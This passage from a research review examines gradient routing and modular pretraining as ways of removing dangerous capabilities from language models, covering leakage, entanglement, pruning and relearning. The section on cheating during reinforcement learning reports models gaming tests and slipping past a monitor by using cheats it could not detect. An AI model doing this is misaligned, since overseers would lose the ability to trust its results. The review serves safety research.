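DEMix, which gives each domain its own expert, failed in the same test. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories. That expert had trained only on labelled forest stories, while the general expert had trained on all the other stories, including unlabelled forest ones. Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption could not occur because only one expert per layer was active at a time. When an unlabelled forest story went through the general expert, the forest expert was off and could not reduce the error, so the general expert learned to predict forest text.

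This is why SGTM keeps the reserved part switched on for unlabelled text, which may let that part absorb what the labels missed.

The same idea can work for behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond, but only some episodes were labelled with the target it reached. Each labelled episode changed only the expert for that target, while unlabelled episodes trained the network normally. After training, they switched off the ghost expert. With labels for 5% of the targets, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

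The agent could see in advance which targets would produce a label, so it could behave differently when its behaviour would go unlabelled. An agent trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty for reaching labelled ghosts, learned to avoid them and go to nearby unlabelled ones. The routed agent avoided this problem because its two behaviours had developed in different experts. It also needed a trained gate between the experts, because without the gate the separation tended to fade during training.

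### Measuring leakage

These experiments show that unlabelled text does less harm with routing, but they don't measure how much of its content the model stores outside the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training SGTM models on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation, with Spanish as the capability to remove. The largest model had 64 million parameters, and the reserved part was one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer.

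They define leakage by comparison with ordinary training:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run).

To find the top number, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. This gave them a curve for converting a loss into an amount of Spanish text. In one SGTM run, they hid the labels on 20% of the Spanish data, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

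965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns from every Spanish story that the filter misses.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish data were unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, at every labelling rate tested, even though the reserved part made up a larger share of them. The reserved part had the same number of neurons and attention heads per layer in every model.

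If this trend continued, routing would become more useful as models grew, but the largest model here is tiny by current standards. Spanish also has many words that English does not, so the two are probably much easier to separate than virology and cell biology. And 965,000 tokens is still as much text as several novels, and a model usually learns the most from the first examples of a subject, so leakage below 1% does not mean that the model has less than 1% of the capability.

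The measurement may also understate SGTM's leakage. To make models of different sizes easier to compare, Shilov and colleagues left out their usual adjustment for tokens that become extremely improbable after deletion. If such tokens account for part of the rise in Spanish loss, the true leakage was higher.

They also looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories without masking, and measured how large each gradient was relative to the weights it would change. Spanish stories mostly affected the reserved weights, and English stories mostly affected the others. The reserved weights also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.

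That fits the second step of absorption, but the evidence for the third is weaker. The ordinary weights received only slightly larger gradients from English than from Spanish, so it is not obvious why so little Spanish leaks into them. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter more than their size, but they did not measure direction. The model had also trained with perfect labels, so the test doesn't show that the same separation develops when many labels are missing from the start.

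### Half the labels in a modular model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports a similar test with GRAM. The researchers removed the labels from half of all the training data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled half as general text. For GRAM, they switched on every module when training on unlabelled text, so that the right module could learn from it even though no label showed which one that was.

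The modules for other subjects learned far less from a text than the relevant module did. When the researchers deleted modules, GRAM lost much more of the sensitive capabilities than the filtered and LoRA models did. So with several modules, absorption can apparently still happen mostly in the relevant one, at least when half of the examples of each subject have correct labels to start the process. The researchers regard this finding as preliminary.

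### Whether to filter or route

The choice between SGTM and filtering depends largely on how many of the target documents the developer can find. Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods in the bilingual model over a wide range of labeling error rates, including cases where English stories were labeled as Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering unless the labels identified every Spanish story, and its advantage was largest when they identified between 40% and 80%. But the SGTM model was usually worse at English, most so when the labels were most accurate.

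Even when the labels missed only 1% of the Spanish data, about 7 million tokens, SGTM removed Spanish clearly better than the ordinary filter and almost as well as a perfect one. However, SGTM finished training only about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training. The loss of general knowledge was smaller in the Wikipedia experiment.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter succeeded, which suggests that missing a few documents matters less for biology than for Spanish. Every Spanish story uses the same basic vocabulary and grammar, so a model can learn much of the language from a small number of them, whereas many facts in virology appear in only a few papers. A broad filter may therefore work well for a developer who can accept losing a lot of harmless biology.

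A developer can't get the full benefit of both filtering and routing on the same text, because absorption needs labelled virology to train the reserved part and filtering would remove that text. But routing can produce a full model as well as a restricted one, and Nardo argues that it would also make dangerous knowledge easier to monitor. An operator could partly switch off a module and see how the model's answers change, or watch for requests that strongly activate it. With filtering, any knowledge that slips through is spread across the network, so there is no particular part to watch.

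Nardo also points out that the reserved part must be large enough to hold the capability, or the network will have to store the rest elsewhere. Nobody has tested this directly with missing labels. The bilingual models showed no sign of such overflow, since leakage fell while the reserved part stayed small, but the Spanish in children's stories takes much less space to store than a whole scientific field.

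Better labels would help with either method. Nardo proposes that people who write dangerous material include a standard marker string for each subject, so that any developer could detect the material automatically. This might work for new safety research, but it would not help with papers already online or with writers who don't cooperate.

The most serious doubt about routing is that most of these tests hid labels at random, whereas real classifiers tend to miss unusual cases. The Spanish stories with hidden labels were just like the labelled ones, so the reserved neurons already had the features needed to predict them. A filter trained on virology papers might catch nearly all of them but miss a discussion of laboratory technique that never names a virus. The reserved neurons might not respond to that discussion either, in which case the rest of the network would learn from it.

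Some evidence suggests that absorption can work with less convenient label errors. The 20 virology tokens were a narrow, unrepresentative label. In the Wikipedia experiment, the labels missed biology in articles about other subjects, but SGTM still removed more biology than filtering out the labelled articles did. Neither experiment tested the documents that a hazardous-biology classifier actually misses. The GRAM paper lists label errors that depend on the data's content as an open question, and these are probably the errors that matter most for virology.

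## Which capabilities can be separated and which resist

Even if labels perfectly identify the documents that teach virology, a model may need the same skills for those documents as for cell biology. A developer can't delete a skill for one subject and keep it for the other.

### What researchers have removed so far

Most of the successful removals involve a language, a topic or a set of facts, such as Spanish, biology articles or the Harry Potter books. Researchers have mostly measured them by how much worse the model became at predicting text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a type of task, but it states its goal entirely as low loss on the datasets to keep and high loss on the ones to remove. The multiple-choice questions used for REX and the fill-in-the-blank questions used for NULLs come closer to testing knowledge,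 but they don't require the model to do anything with it.

These are probably easier to separate than skills such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed, because a model can also learn those skills from chemistry papers and software bug reports.

### Entanglement

Cloud and colleagues call capabilities entangled when the computations behind them overlap or depend on one another. A harmful task may require much of the same knowledge as a harmless one. Some behaviours may be useful for so many tasks that a model learns them from nearly all of its training.

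Suppose growing a dangerous virus takes laboratory technique, the ability to plan a long experiment, and a few facts about that virus. A vaccine researcher needs the technique and the planning too. A developer could delete the facts with little harm to vaccine work, and this would help a lot if the facts were the hard part. If the technique is the hard part, deleting the facts achieves little, and deleting the technique ruins the model for vaccine work. Cybersecurity may have hardly anything separate to delete, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

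Cloud and colleagues argue that data filtering works badly when capabilities are entangled. A model trained without text about weapons may still learn enough from general biology to help build one, but filtering out general biology as well would make the model useless to biologists. Routing could in principle isolate and delete a smaller set of capabilities. Cloud and colleagues concede in a footnote that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing "plausibly enables more efficient tradeoffs".

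The Wikipedia experiment gives this modest claim some support, because SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and did less harm to related sciences. The weak filter harmed those sciences least but left somewhat more biology in the model.

### Skills that build on other skills

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied entanglement in a task where they knew exactly which skills depended on which. The task uses parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits in a set are 1, and 0 otherwise.

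Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit stood for a simple task, giving the parity of its own fixed set of four task bits. When all four control bits were on, the network had to give the parity of all 16 bits in those sets. A network that can already do the simple tasks only has to find the parity of their four answers instead of 16 bits. If the answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the combined answer is 1, because three of them, an odd number, are 1.

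When networks trained on all five tasks in equal shares, so that only a fifth of their examples came from the combined task, 27 of 40 learned that task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it within 2 billion examples.

Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than networks with one, even when the researchers matched the number of weights. The second layer may help with the shortcut, with the first layer computing the simple parities and the second combining them. But networks with a single hidden layer also benefited from the simple tasks, so splitting the steps across layers can't be the whole explanation.

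A developer could very effectively prevent the combined skill by leaving the simple tasks out of the training data, but in the virology case those tasks are ordinary biology. Leaving out only the combined examples would produce a network that lacks just the last step. Michaud and colleagues did not test how fast such a network would learn the combined task, but their results suggest that it would learn much faster than an untrained network.

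This reveals a limitation of the relearning test, which compares a model after deletion with one trained on filtered data. If both models kept the simple skills, both would learn the missing step quickly, and the deletion would pass the test. The test can show that a module held everything the model learned from the forget data, but the model could still acquire the dangerous skill with little further training.

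Michaud and colleagues describe the task as "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in practice. Developers can train good models for some narrow jobs on narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

### Skills that share neurons

In a second experiment, Michaud and colleagues gave networks two groups of tasks that used different bits. Each group had three simple tasks and their combination. They wanted to keep the first combination and remove the second by pruning, which means permanently deleting neurons. They ablated each neuron in turn to find the ones that mattered least to the first combination, deleted those, and briefly trained the network to repair the damage.

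Pruning often failed to separate the two combinations. Even after it had removed as many neurons as possible without losing the first combination, a little training could restore some of the second. Certain neurons mattered to most tasks in both groups, although no task in one group needed an answer from the other. The amount of sharing depended heavily on the random seed. Pruning removed the second combination completely in some networks but not in others trained on the same kind of data.

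A penalty called group lasso worked much better. If *w* stands for the weights attached to one neuron, the penalty is

λ Σ √(Σ w²),

where the inner sum covers one neuron's weights, the outer sum covers all the neurons, and λ sets the strength. Suppose a network needs two weights of 3 and 4. If they belong to the same neuron, the sum is √(9 + 16) = 5, and if they belong to two neurons it is 3 + 4 = 7. Ordinary weight decay would give 25 in both cases. Group lasso therefore favours using fewer neurons and emptying the rest. After 10,000 further steps with this penalty, training only on the first combination, the researchers could prune the network harder and could not recover the second combination at any level of pruning.

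However, the extra training covered only the skill they wanted to keep, which suits a developer who wants a narrow tool. A developer who wants to remove only virology would have to run the training on everything else, and it's unclear whether the penalty would then remove virology from neurons that cell biology also uses.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama 3.2 1B to specialise it in Python code. Pruning a general model and retraining it took less data than training a small model from scratch, even when a larger model taught the small one. But it hardly mattered which parts they pruned. In one comparison, they removed half of the MLP neurons and a fifth of the entries in the residual stream, the running total that layers add to. By the time the carefully pruned model had recovered the original's loss of about 1.3, a randomly pruned one had reached 1.301.

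This result seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that removing the top code neurons from six models left them almost unable to program, but they did not retrain the models. Random pruning must also have deleted many neurons that mattered for Python, and retraining evidently made up for the loss. A capability can therefore depend on particular neurons in a finished model and still be easy for other neurons to take over during retraining.

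The Python result is weaker evidence than it looks. To save computation, the researchers estimated each part's importance from gradients. On a log scale, these estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the true effects of ablation for neurons, but only 0.05 for entries in the running total. Pruning those entries by estimated importance was therefore little better informed than pruning them at random. The researchers also didn't test the pruned models' other abilities, so the experiment can't show whether pruning for Python removes them.

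Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a large model's abilities come from many separate circuits, each for its own task, or from one general algorithm. If the circuits are separate, a developer can in principle keep some and discard others. If there is one general algorithm, narrow models as strong as general ones may be very hard to make. The parity networks had some of both, with distinct tasks and shared neurons.

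### Moving from knowledge to behaviour

Entanglement might matter less if the developer isolates a tendency instead of a skill. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing a model needs to do something, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether the model does it. Finding the shortest path to a ghost is a capability, and choosing to take it is a disposition. They expect dispositions to be easier to separate. For example, a security researcher and a criminal hacker may have the same skills and differ only in how they use them.

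Their gridworld experiment, with its separate experts for reaching a diamond and a ghost, is a small test of this idea. A gate gives the diamond expert a weight *g* between 0 and 1, and the agent acts on

g × (diamond expert's output) + (1 − g) × (ghost expert's output).

During training, the agent earns the same reward for reaching the diamond as for reaching the other target, so it shows a preference for diamonds only when the researchers set *g* to 1 after training.

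This still beat ordinary training when only 1% of targets had labels. The agent played at least 10 million episodes, so even 1% of them is at least 100,000. Training only on labelled episodes did badly at low labelling rates no matter how long it ran, because they were not typical of the full set.

The routed agent almost never set out for the ghost alone, but it still walked into the ghost if it lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Switching off the ghost expert stopped the agent from pursuing ghosts but didn't make it avoid them. With 10% of targets labelled, its best score was about 0.2 lower than that of an agent whose training data always included the true outcome, on a scale where a diamond is worth 1 and a ghost −1.

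Cloud and colleagues call this a "simplistic, narrow setting". The two goals are mirror images, so the diamond expert can play the whole game by itself. In a more realistic system, the remaining part might face situations that only the deleted part had been trained to handle. The usual remedy is more training after the deletion, but if the goal was to remove an unwanted disposition, the new training could teach it again. Cloud and colleagues suggest using only carefully labelled data at that stage.

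### Isolating cheating during reinforcement learning

Ward and colleagues tested this approach on much larger models, by routing what a model learned from detected cheating into neurons that they later deleted. In their arithmetic puzzles, the monitor detected only one way of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When they used the same monitor to penalise cheating, the model gave up that method and learned another. On about 26% of attempts, it deleted the part of the test that stops it from using a number twice. A developer relying on this monitor would have thought the model was honest. With routing, the undetected methods never took hold, even before the neurons were deleted.

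One likely reason is that a model already earning the reward through one kind of cheating has little to gain from discovering another. This can't explain everything, because in some smaller experiments the models used undetected cheats throughout training and the deletion still removed them. In one of these, a model earned a bonus for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers to simple questions, but the monitor ignored "indeed". The model learned to say "indeed" consistently when trained with a penalty, but with routing it never learned which words the monitor would miss. The smaller routing runs also penalised detected cheating in the version of the model meant for release, so routing was not solely responsible for the results. Absorption may have helped, but Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for it weak. In exploratory tests, they did not find the clear separation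 of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

The cheating that the deleted neurons had learned extended beyond the training puzzles. On a different set of programming problems, the complete model cheated about 40% of the time, mostly by writing the visible test's answers into its program, which the arithmetic puzzles had never allowed. After the deletion, the rate was about 10%, close to the original model's 11.5%. But the result depended on the problem's format. In four of five versions that looked less like the training puzzles, the complete model cheated about as often as the original, and the deletion lowered its scores by 3 to 7 points.

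Routing also failed in a sorting task where the model came to cheat on every prompt, which left no honest attempts to reinforce. In a version of the arithmetic puzzles where only half the prompts allowed cheating, a simpler method called inoculation prompting did just as well as routing. It adds a special instruction to the prompts during training and removes it afterwards.

In the experiment with recorded coding sessions, half of the sessions contained cheating, and Ward and colleagues labelled a random fifth of those. When told to cheat, the final 32-billion-parameter model never did, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered sessions each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Deleting a set of neurons that had learned to cheat can't by itself explain why the model cheated less than the original, so the remaining neurons must have changed its behaviour too. Ward and colleagues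 add that developers may not want a model that ignores such an instruction. They trained only one model per method and tested each on 99 tasks. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods produced little cheating.

The original model's weights stayed frozen throughout. The deletion removed a recently learned tendency but left the model's ability to cheat in place. That may be enough for a company that wants an honest coding assistant. It would not be enough for virology, because an attacker can supply the motive and needs only the model's ability.

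### Rebuilding a removed capability

Deleting a module removes knowledge from the weights, but a model could still regain the capability. Three ways came up in the discussion under the GRAM post: learning from the prompt, reasoning from what the model still knows, and continued training. The reply defending the method addressed only the prompt, and its argument about how much text an attacker would need is strongest when a whole field is missing. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a single relevant passage, so someone who needs one missing fact may have to paste in very little text.

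Existing experiments offer less evidence on reasoning. The NULLs apparently inferred a few removed facts from related articles. The parity networks suggest that a missing skill may be easy to recover when its components remain. The GRAM models had at most 5 billion parameters and learned only to predict text, so they were probably too weak to work out much virology. Their results can't show what a stronger model could do if it kept its knowledge of cell biology and had time to reason. A direct test would give a restricted model a long reasoning budget on virology problems and compare it with the complete model.

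Continued training is the case most like the relearning tests. If the virology module is off while the model trains on virology text, the general weights will learn from that text. An attacker might struggle to collect as much text as the SGTM model needed to relearn biology, but a system that keeps training on its users' documents could gradually train on that much. The developer could keep routing virology text into the module, but would then need to label the users' documents.

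All of this applies equally to data filtering, as noted in the reply under Roland and colleagues' post. It limits what we can expect from either method, so it is no reason to prefer filtering to GRAM.

### Keeping the separation through instruction tuning

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on example requests and good responses, and they often add reinforcement learning afterwards. The main evidence that separation survives further training comes from fine-tuning on ordinary text, which did not undo the effects of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering and undid only part of the removal in REX. Neither test involved turning a model with removable modules into an assistant.

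The result may depend on when the developer switches the module off. If it is off during instruction tuning, the assistant learns to work without it, but any virology in the examples will train the general weights. The module will also be absent from the tuning, so it may not work well when a vetted laboratory switches it back on. Tuning every combination of four modules separately would take 16 runs, which would give up part of GRAM's advantage, although these runs are much shorter than pretraining.

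If the module stays on, it can learn virology from the examples, but it may also learn part of how to be a good assistant, and deleting it would remove that too. Ward and colleagues suspect that this happened in some of their runs, because attempts that the monitor did not flag trained both sets of neurons. To counter this, they switched on only the permanent set for part of the training. This made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzles. In two of the six smaller tasks, leaving out this step reduced performance on the intended task to almost nothing, and in a third, performance fell below the original model's level.

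A developer could combine these approaches by labelling the tuning examples and applying GRAM's rules to them, including its random switching of modules for general text. Ward and colleagues' experiments make this more plausible by showing that routing can work during reinforcement learning. But Ward and colleagues added new neurons to a frozen model, whereas instruction tuning often updates all the weights, including those that must stay free of virology knowledge for GRAM to work.

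### Judging a claim of isolation

These questions are worth asking of any claim that a developer has isolated a capability:

- What did the researchers remove: a topic, some facts, a skill or a tendency? Did they test that directly, or only how well the model predicts text?
- Did they compare the result with a model trained on filtered data, and with deleting a random part of the same size?
- How much did the closest harmless subject suffer?
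- How much fine-tuning data brings the capability back, and does a filtered model need as much?
- Can the model do the task with a relevant passage in the prompt, or with plenty of time to reason?
- Did the labels have the kinds of errors that a real classifier makes, or did the researchers hide some at random?
- If the target is a behaviour, does the deletion also remove forms of it that the monitor can't detect?
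- Did they test the separation again after instruction tuning?
- Does the result hold for several seeds, and for models close in size to the one the developer plans to release?
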